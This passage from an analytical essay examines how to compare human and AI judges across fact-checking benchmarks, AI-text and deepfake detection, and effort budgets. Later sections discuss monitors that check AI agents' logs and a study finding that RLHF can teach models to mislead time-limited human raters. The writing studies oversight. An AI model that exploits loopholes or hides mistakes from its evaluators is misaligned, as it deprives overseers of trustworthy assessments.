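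The students first labelled the claims alone and then audited three models in turn, each stronger than the last. The first two ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the third on GPT-5. Huang and colleagues told the students that both their own labels and the models' verdicts contained mistakes, but did not say how good each model was. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

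The 90.9% is therefore a hybrid judge's score, while the 60.8% is the score of people working alone. Converting the first audit's published percentages to whole numbers of claims shows what each side contributed.

| Before the first audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the student right | 23 | 19 |
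| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| All | 143 | 115 |

The model was right on 104 claims (73%), the students on 87 (61%) and the audited labels on 115 (80%), which shows complementarity, at least on these claims. The students accepted 80% of the model's correct challenges and only 17% of its wrong ones, so they did much more than defer to it. The procedure is weak in the row where both were wrong, because nobody looks at a claim again when the model and the person make the same mistake.

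Some of the improvement may have little to do with the models' arguments. The same hidden claims came back in every round, so a student could judge a disputed claim up to four times. The three audits also added about 50% to the expert time used in the first round. The students did not learn the answers until the end, but no comparison group judged the disputed claims again without a model's argument. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 30-point gain came from the arguments and how much came from having another try. It also doesn't show that experts would get 90.9% of new claims right on a first reading with the strongest model's help.

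The final labels then served as the benchmark for comparing models. The GPT-5 system scored 87.2%, but it had helped to determine the labels, since every challenge the students accepted changed a label to the challenger's verdict. Systems that had never challenged a label, such as SAFE, didn't have this advantage. Running on GPT-4.1, SAFE scored 55.9%, slightly less than the 59% or so that a judge would get by calling every claim supported. SAFE checks facts against short search results, but claims in a literature review often need evidence from several parts of a paper, so its lead over crowd workers on simpler facts is weak evidence of how it would do here.

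### Errors in the gold labels

Huang and colleagues also ran their system, DeepFact-Eval, on three older fact-checking data sets and examined the cases where its verdicts differed from the gold labels. One data set, SciFact, pairs scientific claims with abstracts. Its gold label for "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" was "true". The paired abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene, but an odds ratio of 2.26 (95% interval 0.99 to 5.15) for carriers of one rare mutation. DeepFact-Eval labelled the claim false, and the researchers agreed.

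On SciFact as a whole, the model disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, for an accuracy of 84.6%. In 12 of those cases, reviewers decided that the abstract did not justify the label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasoning behind the label with the model's reasoning, without knowing which was which. They couldn't settle seven, preferred the data set's label in six and the model's verdict in four. From this, Huang and colleagues estimated the model's true accuracy at 94.7%.

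That estimate is probably too high. It counts the model as correct on all 12 poorly supported labels, but a label can be correct even if the cited abstract doesn't prove it. The review also covered only items where the model and the gold label disagreed, so it missed any where both were wrong in the same way. The corrections could therefore raise the model's score but never lower it. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the items on which they agreed.

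On ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions with AI answers, the model's verdicts differed from the experts' on 90 of 200 claims that experts had labelled "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect". When new experts judged 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the model on 28. But the new experts could use search engines and AI tools, so they may have shared some of the model's sources and perhaps its mistakes.

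Errors in gold labels also tend to go in one direction. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) studied labels for whether a text is factually consistent with its source. When experts reconsidered their labels, 69.3% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had found a problem that the other had missed. Crowd workers agreed with one another barely more often than by chance. Of the examples they unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and corrected labels. As in the 100-sentence example, labels that miss problems inflate the false positive rate of a model that finds more problems than the labellers did.

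Sometimes a gold label is disputed because people haven't agreed on what counts as an error. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether software can recognise "hallucinated" citations in a bibliography. About a quarter of the hallucinated citations in its test set refer to a real paper but get a detail wrong, such as the conference where it appeared. Kim and colleagues scored 20 systems with three different treatments of these citations, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well verdicts match labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. When these citations counted as hallucinations, a rule-based checker that passed doubtful cases to a model came first with 0.94, and the rule-based checker alone scored 0.74. When they were left out, the scores were 0.94 and 0.85. When flagging them counted as a false accusation, the scores were 0.67 and 0.69, and the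 rule-based checker alone came first. Conferences also disagree on the definition. The 2026 instructions for the machine learning conference ICML exclude a wrong venue, while ICLR's account of its screening that year includes "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".

### Agreement as a ceiling

Studies that use agreement between people as a benchmark often treat it as an upper limit, on the grounds that a model can't be expected to agree with fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other.

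Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, used this approach to assess Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that users of the social network X can ask to check a post. Users sent the two chatbots 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either chatbot agreed with them.

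Grok was not necessarily wrong about 45.5% of the posts. The fact-checkers gave different ratings to the same post 36% of the time, and they can't both have been right in those cases. Some of the disagreements were also mild. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, but one rated the post "true" and the other "false" in just 13.6% of cases. In the rest of their disagreements, at least one of them gave a rating in between.

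Agreement with a fact-checker can be well below accuracy. Suppose that every claim is either true or false, that each fact-checker is right 80% of the time, and that errors by fact-checkers and models are all independent. Two fact-checkers then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that is right 75% of the time agrees with a fact-checker 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and a perfect model would agree 80% of the time.

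So the agreement between people isn't really a ceiling for models. In this example a model can exceed it, and one that does is more accurate than the fact-checkers. A perfect model would agree with the fact-checkers only as often as they are right, which is 80% of the time here. But a model can also reach 80% by sharing some of their mistakes, and an evaluator who sees only the agreement rate can't tell the two models apart.

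Versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the chatbot on X did. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, but with 100 posts, the true rates could differ by several points in either direction. A result for "Grok" therefore depends on which version the evaluator tested.

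Agreement between models and people is more informative when broken down by whether the people agreed with each other. In *ReviewMap* (2026), five people and a panel of three frontier models classified the same 470 comments from peer reviews. The panel matched the people 97.2% of the time when all five agreed, but matched their majority only 74.6% of the time when they were split. Most of the panel's apparent errors were therefore on comments that people also found ambiguous.

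The panel matched the human majority on 91.5% of all comments, while pairs of people agreed on 88.1%. This gap doesn't show that the panel was better than a person. Pooling removes some individual errors, so a majority label is easier to match than one person's label, and the panel's own verdicts were pooled too. A fairer test would score each person against the majority of the other four people, and score a single model against that same majority.

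No comparison of judges is very useful when people barely agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to classify how AI systems respond when a user disagrees with them. The model's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts, which leaves a usable signal. In the astronomy pilot in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), kappa between people was 0.17. The paper concludes that the next version of the task needs fewer labels and clearer criteria, and that researchers should measure human agreement again before scoring any judge against those labels.

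### When models make the same mistakes

In the same astronomy pilot, two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60, but no model agreed nearly as well with people. Testing the models only against each other would have made the labels seem fairly reliable. Agreement between the models can't show whether they shared an understanding of the categories or a bias.

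HALLMARK offers a clearer case because the labels could be checked against databases. Kim and colleagues had at first wrongly labelled some real papers as fabricated, and corrected this in an audit. They then gave 52 of these papers and 80 fabricated citations from real incidents to three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. The models' majority vote correctly classified 97.5% of the fabricated citations but only 17 of the 52 real papers. If Kim and colleagues had checked their labels with this vote, they would have kept about two thirds of these 52 errors.

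The 52 papers were unusually difficult, since the original labelling process had got them wrong. Kim and colleagues also counted "uncertain" as "fabricated", which made the models look more suspicious of papers than they were. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models, wrongly flagged only 16% of real papers. Models also differ in how often they make the same errors. Of 27 papers that the audit had restored in one part of the data, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 only eight.

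Still, majority votes did worse than some single models. The DeepSeek model alone was right on 87% of the 132 citations, while the three-model majority was right on 72%. If the three models had kept their individual accuracies but made mistakes independently, their majority would have been right on about 82%. In a larger vote among 12 models on the main test, the majority caught 78% of hallucinated citations and wrongly flagged 19% of real ones. Opus 4.7 alone caught 91% and wrongly flagged 15%.

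One likely cause is that models tend to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. When Kim and colleagues tested 12 models on papers from 2024 and 2025, eight wrongly flagged 60% to 89% of the real ones. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% on older papers to 76% on these. Most of these papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so models voting together may agree that a paper is fake only because none of them was trained on it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data, wrongly flagged only 12% and 7%. Someone with access to a library catalogue would have no reason to make this mistake, so a human check is more useful here than a fourth model.

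Agreement between models can still be useful evidence once an evaluator has checked it against people. In *ReviewMap*, a panel of open-weight models matched the human majority on 95.8% of the comments where all its members agreed, and on 56.5% of those where they didn't. An evaluator could reasonably have people start with the comments where the models disagreed. But the evaluator has to measure how reliable unanimous verdicts are on the same kind of item the panel will judge, since a unanimous panel would have been a poor guide to recent papers in HALLMARK.

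### What evidence the judge can see

A model's fact-checking score can triple with different evidence, so a comparison with people has to state what evidence each side had. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without evidence, standard models had macro-F1 scores (here, the average F1 over the six ratings) of about 0.1 to 0.3. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reasoning before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but inconsistently. With summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best model reached 0.90.

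DeVerna and colleagues see this as a sign that models lack access to good information more than the ability to reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the gold label, so a model only had to recognise which summary was about the claim and copy its rating. The score of 0.90 shows that the search reliably found the right article and that models can use it, which would be valuable in a product that looks up existing fact-checks. It doesn't show how well a model would judge a claim that nobody had checked. Models with web search could also find PolitiFact's verdicts, and PolitiFact was the source they cited most often.

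The low scores are just as hard to compare with human ability. Nobody tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings without looking at PolitiFact, and given how often the fact-checkers disagreed about posts on X, another professional would probably get many of them wrong too. The scoring also penalizes confusing "True" with "Mostly True" as much as confusing "True" with "Pants on Fire". An earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite reduced the scale to true and false, and GPT-3, a much older model, got nearly 70% right.

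Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) controlled the evidence more carefully in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim against pages from a fixed list of websites, which left out two fact-checking sites so that no page would give away a verdict. Six models then received different amounts of evidence and judged the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores.

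| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444 to 0.490 |
| The passage that decides the claim | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691 to 0.752 |
| The page around that passage | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.670 |
| Excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458 to 0.624 |

When the six models were given only the deciding passage, their scores were all within 0.08 of each other. When they had to choose among several pages, the gap between best and worst grew to 0.25. A test that supplied only the passage would miss most of the difference between a small model and a frontier one. Even the hardest condition was easier than real fact-checking, because the researchers had already done the search and made sure the excerpts included the deciding passage.

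The same applies to people. Two additional annotators, given 50 of the claims with their deciding passages, both matched the gold label on 47 of them. That looks much better than the 0.77 or less that the models scored when given the passages, but the models' scores are macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The annotators' success also doesn't show that people would have found the right passage, only that they can see what it implies once they have it. The rule for combining the original verdicts suggests that finding the passage was often the hard part, because a claim's gold label was "supported" if one annotator found evidence for it and two found nothing.

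Giving people and models the same material isn't always fair, either. The annotators had read the original question and the whole AI answer around each claim. When Niwa and colleagues also gave these to the models, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, one of the small models, called supported rose from 54% to 93%, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370. The two frontier models' macro-F1 fell much less. An evaluator should use separate data before the test to choose the material that suits each judge, and report the choice.

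### Which claims count

Niwa and colleagues also recorded whether each claim directly answered the question or only added background. If the question is whether ambulances in Japan are free, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is a direct answer, and a remark about hospital fees is background. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, and all six models judged them less accurately than the background claims. The difference was statistically clear for three of the models.

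The choice of claims can decide which judge scores higher. With full pages as evidence, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 were effectively tied across all claims, at 74.6% and 74.1% correct. On direct answers, GPT-5.1 was significantly more accurate, at 70.7% to Sonnet 5's 67.0%. Sonnet 5 offset this gap by scoring higher on the background claims, which outnumbered the direct answers by about five to two.

Other studies weight claims differently, often with little discussion of the effect. SAFE gives a fact from a digression the same weight as the answer's central claim. Huang and colleagues chose sentences that were important to the report's argument, and oversampled those that a model had already marked as doubtful. This was a sensible use of scarce expert time, but the 27% rate of unsupported claims they found is probably higher than the rate across whole reports. Because of this sampling, their experts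 also faced a different task from SAFE's crowd workers, so the experts' 60.8% can't be compared with the crowd workers' results to rank the two groups.

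## Detection studies: AI-written text and agents' errors

Gold labels are easier to get for detecting AI-written text, because researchers can generate the AI texts themselves. The results of detection studies differ mostly because the studies used different judges.

For years, studies usually found that people can't tell AI-written text from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators correctly identified whether the author was a human or a machine 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, when guessing would have scored 50%. In the GPT-3 experiments, they answered "human" two thirds of the time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises later work, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. By 2024, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, treated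 it as settled that people cannot reliably tell the difference.

Few of these studies chose people for their experience with AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes studies of 600 crowd workers, 45 mental health clinicians, 63 university lecturers, and eight spine surgery faculty and fellows. The clinicians and surgeons couldn't tell AI texts from human ones even in their own fields. The lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts (the TPR) and 64% of human ones (an FPR of 36%), which gives a d-prime of about 0.5.

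An average near chance can also hide people who are good at the task. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) gave AI-written and human-written news almost identical scores on average, but those who said they knew more about fake news tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Each participant made only about two judgments, too few to show whether any individual was skilled.

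### Three hundred articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, looked for individuals who are good at detecting AI-written text. They used 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a model wrote the other half to the same titles and roughly the same lengths. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in two batches the researchers also had the AI text disguised. For each article, people judged whether a human or a model wrote it, rated their confidence and explained their answer in writing. Nobody told them which answers were wrong.

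On the first batch, four non-experts, who rarely or never used AI for writing, had a TPR of 57% and an FPR of 52%, which is close to chance. Five experts, who often used it for writing or editing, had a TPR of 93% and an FPR of about 4%. The d-prime was roughly 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.2 for the experts. The non-experts were almost as confident as the experts (4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4). They tended to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words and phrases models overuse.

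Only the five experts judged the other four batches. Their majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, an o1-pro text that they judged to be human-written.

### How the choice of judge changes the winner

Russell and colleagues also ran several detectors on the same articles, including the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero and the open-source method Binoculars. The table's results cover all 300 articles, except those for the non-experts, who judged only the first 60.

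| Judge | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 99.3% | 0% |
| Average single expert | 87% | 5.6% |
| Expert with the lowest TPR | 59% | 2% |
| Average non-expert | 57% | 52% |
| Pangram, in two modes | 98% and 99.3% | 2% and 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 84% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, set for accuracy | 67% | 1.3% |
| Binoculars, set for few false alarms | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 71% | 6.7% |

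(The GPTZero figure is the average of its five batches, slightly below the overall figure in the paper.)

Someone could use this experiment to report that people beat machines, by comparing the experts' vote with GPTZero, or the opposite, by comparing Pangram with the average expert. The vote made one mistake and Pangram made five or six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pangram did better than each individual expert.

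The comparison also depends on the detector's threshold. At its first setting, Binoculars was better than the weakest expert on both rates. At the stricter setting, it caught 40% of the AI articles, compared with the same expert's 59%. Researchers often score detectors at a fixed FPR, but Russell and colleagues note that they could not easily hold their annotators to one.

The weakest expert's results show the risk of relying on one person. This copyeditor, who used ChatGPT daily, caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. o1-pro wrote more informally, and the copyeditor took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. An employer who hired this person based on the first 180 articles would have had no warning that their accuracy would drop.

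The majority vote still worked because the other four experts rarely made the same mistakes. With one member always wrong, at least three of the remaining four had to be right. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have caught about 97% of the disguised articles, given their individual TPRs. It caught all 30. The experts looked at different things, such as invented names, the flow of the article or whether quotations sounded natural, which probably made shared mistakes less likely. However, the study compares five paid readers with one run of a detector.

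### How the experts were chosen

One of the first five annotators, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. In the main text of the paper, Russell and colleagues say that they then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and that all four did similarly well. The appendix shows that they selected these four from ten recruits, who often used AI and had worked as editors or writers. The ten first took a short test of five articles, each of which at most two of the original annotators had judged correctly. Five people got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first batch, where four of them reached the required 54 out of 60.

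So six of the ten people with the right background did not qualify. The five experts were accurate partly because the researchers had kept only accurate people, so the study can't show that frequent users in general are this good. It also can't show that the other six were poor judges, because a person who was right about 70% of such difficult articles would fail the five-article test nearly half the time.

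The four recruits were selected for their scores on the first batch, which tends to inflate those scores. Suppose many people are each right 85% of the time. On 60 articles, about 18% of them would score 54 or more by luck, and those who did would average 91%. Reporting that 91% would overstate their skill by six points, because they would average 85% on new articles.

The experts' results on the later batches therefore suggest that luck did not play a large part in their selection, because otherwise their accuracy should have dropped as soon as the articles changed. Their average individual accuracy was 95% on the first batch, then 92% and 95% on the next two. It fell to 88% and 83% on the o1-pro batches, but mostly because of the one copyeditor.

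Using these 300 articles to choose the best detector creates the same bias. Anyone who calls Pangram the best detector because it ranked first here should also test it on other articles, as several researchers have since done.

### The best people and typical people

Russell and colleagues say they wanted to find the upper bound of human performance, which is a reasonable aim. The results from their five experts show whether an organisation willing to search for good judges could rely on them. The organisers of a literary prize, or a newspaper investigating a serious accusation, might well search for such judges.

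Studies of typical people show what happens if nobody looks for experts. If a university leaves detection to its lecturers, the relevant numbers are closer to the review's 57% and 36% for lecturers than to the experts' 93% and 4%. A study of typical readers is also the right one for predicting how many people a fake news article would deceive.

To support a claim that a model should replace human judges, a study needs to compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the job. If the job is open to anyone, a comparison with five people who passed two rounds of selection would make the model look too weak. The model would look too strong if it were compared with crowd workers when the employer already screens its reviewers. The employer can find out which comparison is fair by testing its actual reviewers on items that weren't used to hire them.

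### What zero false alarms can show

The experts' vote flagged none of 150 human-written articles, but its true FPR may be above zero. A judge with an FPR of 2% would flag none of 150 such articles about 5% of the time, since 0.98^150 is 0.048. As a rule of thumb, zero false alarms on n sound items is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 3/n.

A false positive rate of 2% is high when few articles are AI-written. If an editor used the vote on 10,000 submissions, of which 100 were AI-written, it would catch about 99 of those. At that false positive rate, it would also flag 198 of the 9,900 human-written submissions, so two in three flags would be wrong. To be confident that no more than one flag in ten would be wrong, the researchers would have needed to test the vote on about 2,700 human-written articles and get no false positives. They paid each annotator $2 an article, so five annotators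 would have cost about $27,000.

Automated detectors can judge enough texts to measure a low false positive rate precisely, though researchers don't always use enough. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero from 200 human texts, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of 1.5%. Larger tests support a much lower rate for Pangram, which flagged two of 20,100 control pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) and one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). The abstracts study also found that the share of AI-rewritten abstracts Pangram missed depended strongly on which model had rewritten them, so a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that the true positive rate will stay high when new models come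 out.

These tests rely on texts that researchers can trust were written by humans, which usually means old ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of these authors surely used AI, but nobody knows how many, so researchers can't treat the figures as false positive rates.

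Using one detector to label texts for another doesn't solve this. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118. GPTZero has a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 2% with Pangram's labels as gold, while Pangram has a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 18% with GPTZero's labels as gold. Pangram labelled the article as AI in 108 of the 118 disagreements, and the comparison can't show which detector was right.

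### Current models as detectors

GPT-4o was a mediocre detector of AI-written text in 2025, but newer models are much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models one text at a time, with a simple prompt and no tools. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the current version of Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one.

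One false alarm in 9,687 leaves room for an FPR of about 0.05%. For the editor with 10,000 submissions, that would mean five wrong flags beside 97 right ones. On 812 news articles published after the models' release, however, Carbon flagged 0.5%, and at that rate a third of the editor's flags would be wrong. The only evidence that people wrote those articles is that Pangram said so, and some may have come from newer models. (One of the paper's authors works at Pangram's developer.)

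The definition of AI writing affects these scores too. Desai and colleagues count human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In the lightest version of one data set, the editing changed a median of 2% of the words. Fable 5.2 recognised 81% of the texts with human ideas and AI prose, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-written ones. Pangram is designed to ignore light editing, so the researchers left it out of that part of the comparison.

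No people judged these texts. The five experts from 2025 might do just as well on text from current models, or they might all fail as the copyeditor did with o1-pro. Even if they are still as accurate, they cost far more. Checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At $2 an article, one expert would cost $2,000 and all five would cost $10,000.

### Deepfakes

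Research on faked images, sound and video has the same problem with averages. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They found an average accuracy of 55.5% (95% interval 48.9% to 62.1%) and concluded that people are not significantly better than chance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of faces, found an average of 56.1% and concluded that people are better than chance. The averages are nearly the same, so the conclusions differ mainly because the two averages were estimated with different precision.

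Neither average is a good guide to accuracy on a particular task. Stockner and colleagues found large differences between studies, and some results are far from 56%. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, people recruited online correctly judged 72% to 87% of the videos, depending on the kind of video. Training and aids help somewhat. Accuracy was 65% in the experiments on improving detection that Diel and colleagues pooled, and 62% in the similar group in the newer analysis.

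The choice of fakes matters as much as the choice of people. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, removed generated faces with visible flaws, such as warping, before having 2,203 undergraduates rate 200 faces each. That makes sense for studying convincing fakes, but it excludes the ones people would catch most easily. A detector that relies on traces invisible to people may lose much less accuracy. With videos, people outperformed both algorithms, the better of which was close to chance. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, also found that people outperformed detectors, particularly on poorer-quality video.

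In *Warning*, a study of faked speech, how people compared with automated detectors depended on the kind of speech and on whether listeners' answers were averaged. Single listeners had an AUC of 74% to 76%, and averaging all listeners' answers to each clip raised it to 94% to 96%. The detectors had an AUC of 100% on the kind of speech they had been trained on and 25% on other speech, which means they usually rated real clips there as more suspicious than fake ones. A single listener therefore did worse than the detectors on familiar speech and much better on unfamiliar speech, while the averaged answers nearly matched the detectors even on familiar speech.

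### Errors in agents' records

AI agents keep a log of what they do during a task, and a monitor can check the log for mistakes. If these mistakes are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well the monitor works. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing teams of agents, in which a model checks each log for nine kinds of failure, such as forgetting earlier information or giving an answer that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. To test the monitor, the researchers labelled 100 logs by hand for all nine kinds, making 900 yes-or-no judgments. Four models agreed with these labels 94.9% to 96.6% of the time.

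The paper doesn't report how many of the 900 labels were "yes", so the agreement is hard to interpret. A monitor that always answered "no" would make one mistake for every real failure. GPT-4o-mini, the system's default monitor, made 46 mistakes, and the best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, made 31. If there were fewer than 31 real failures, always answering "no" would have beaten all four models.

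| Real failures among the 900 | Score for always "no" | Possible TPR of GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (11%) | 89% | 54% to 100% |
| 45 (5%) | 95% | 0% to 100% |
| 27 (3%) | 97% | 0% to 100% |

The TPR range is so wide because the 46 mistakes could be misses, false alarms or a mixture. Yue and colleagues also tried replacing the monitor with one that answered "yes" at random 11% of the time. If they chose 11% to match the real failure rate, the first row applies, and the models were better than always answering "no". But they may have chosen it for some other reason. Kappa is just as sensitive to the failure rate. If GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" as often as the human labelers did, its kappa would be about 0.74 at a failure rate of 11% and 0.46 at 5%.

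Counting judgments instead of logs also makes the monitor look more reliable. If the 46 mistakes were each in a different log, only 54 of the 100 logs had all nine answers right. Some of the nine questions were also probably easy. One was whether the agents checked their work properly, and the monitor's instructions give the example of a log that contains none of the system's dedicated checking steps.

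The system's overall results don't show how good the monitor is, because they hardly depended on it. With the random monitor, the agents' accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 83.0% to 81.2%.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with accuracy by using a balanced test and reporting misses and false alarms separately. The test has 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI systems, each paired with an acceptable response to the same task. Across 22 models, those with fewer misses generally had more false alarms, which suggests that the models differ at least partly in their threshold for flagging misbehaviour. The test is probably easier than real monitoring in the category where a model exploits loopholes in its task, because the researchers removed doubtful cases by keeping only examples that two experts both considered misbehaviour.

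Neither study compared people with models as judges, and *AutoRAS* used human labels as the gold labels. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did compare people with a classifier, but on single permission requests instead of whole logs. Part of Yang and colleagues' test would suit a direct comparison. For its examples of models following a misleading hint, the researchers kept only cases in which the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hint's wrong answer with it. These labels come from how the researchers built the examples, so human reviewers and model monitors could both be scored against them.

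## Time, tools and attention

Equal effort has no single meaning when people and models judge the same items. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or about 3,700 words. Most adults would need a quarter of an hour to read that passage once. A model reads it in seconds, so a three-minute limit severely restricts a person but barely affects a model.

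### Four ways to match effort

Equal clock time gives every judge the same limit per item, say ten minutes. This makes sense for live monitoring, where an agent's action has to wait for the verdict. But it usually favours the model, which can go over an item dozens of times while a person reads it once.

An equal-cost comparison gives each judge the same budget. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of medical diagnosis, puts the cost of running its AI system at about $0.15 a case. Its physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $20, enough to run the AI about 130 times.

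Equal information and tools means that both judges see the same material and may look up the same things. This rule can still favor one judge. A model has absorbed much of the medical literature in training, while a physician would open a textbook, so banning references for both takes more away from the physician. The rule can also limit both judges to the inputs the model can handle. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which the AI relied on text alone, whereas clinicians at work also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Giving clinicians only the same text would equalize the information but take away part of what they normally work with.

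The last option is to let each side work at its best. The person gets plenty of time, reference materials and colleagues to consult, and the model gets its best prompt, a search engine and repeated attempts. This is expensive, and it measures what each side could do rather than what it usually does.

The fair way to match judges' time and tools depends on the claim being tested, as does the choice of people. If a model is meant to replace a company's reviewers, those reviewers should have the same time and tools in the test as at work. If the claim is that the model judges better than any human can, the test should compare it with people at their best.

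### When the winner depends on the budget

Suppose a person and a model each choose between two answers, and their accuracy rises with time according to

accuracy after t minutes = 0.5 + (ceiling − 0.5) × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where τ sets how slowly a judge improves. The person has a ceiling of 95% and a τ of 20 minutes. The model has a ceiling of 82% and a τ of one minute.

| Minutes per item | Person | Model | Leader |
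|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 80% | Model, by 24 points |
| 10 | 68% | 82% | Model, by 14 points |
| 30 | 85% | 82% | Person, by 3 points |
| 60 | 93% | 82% | Person, by 11 points |

The curves cross at about 25 minutes, so a researcher who allowed ten minutes could report that the model beats people, and one who allowed an hour could report the opposite. Each result would be correct for its time limit. If the person costs $1 a minute, the curves cross at $25 an item, which is too much for an overseer who can afford only $5 an item.

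The model's curve is flat here because it cannot use the extra time. If it could search for more evidence or pool many attempts, its ceiling might rise, and the curves might cross later or not at all. An evaluator therefore needs to test both sides at several budgets.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts on machine learning research tasks. The agents did better when both had a short time budget, and the experts did better when both had a long one. Those agents are long out of date, so the budget at which the experts overtook them is a poor guide to current models. RE-Bench also tested research rather than judging. A researcher can use extra hours to run more experiments, while a judge may soon have nothing left to check. Even so, comparing judges at only one time budget can't settle which side is better.

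### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot in the time allowed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings, and a language model then learns to earn high rewards from it. If the raters often miss certain mistakes, the language model can keep making them and still earn high rewards.

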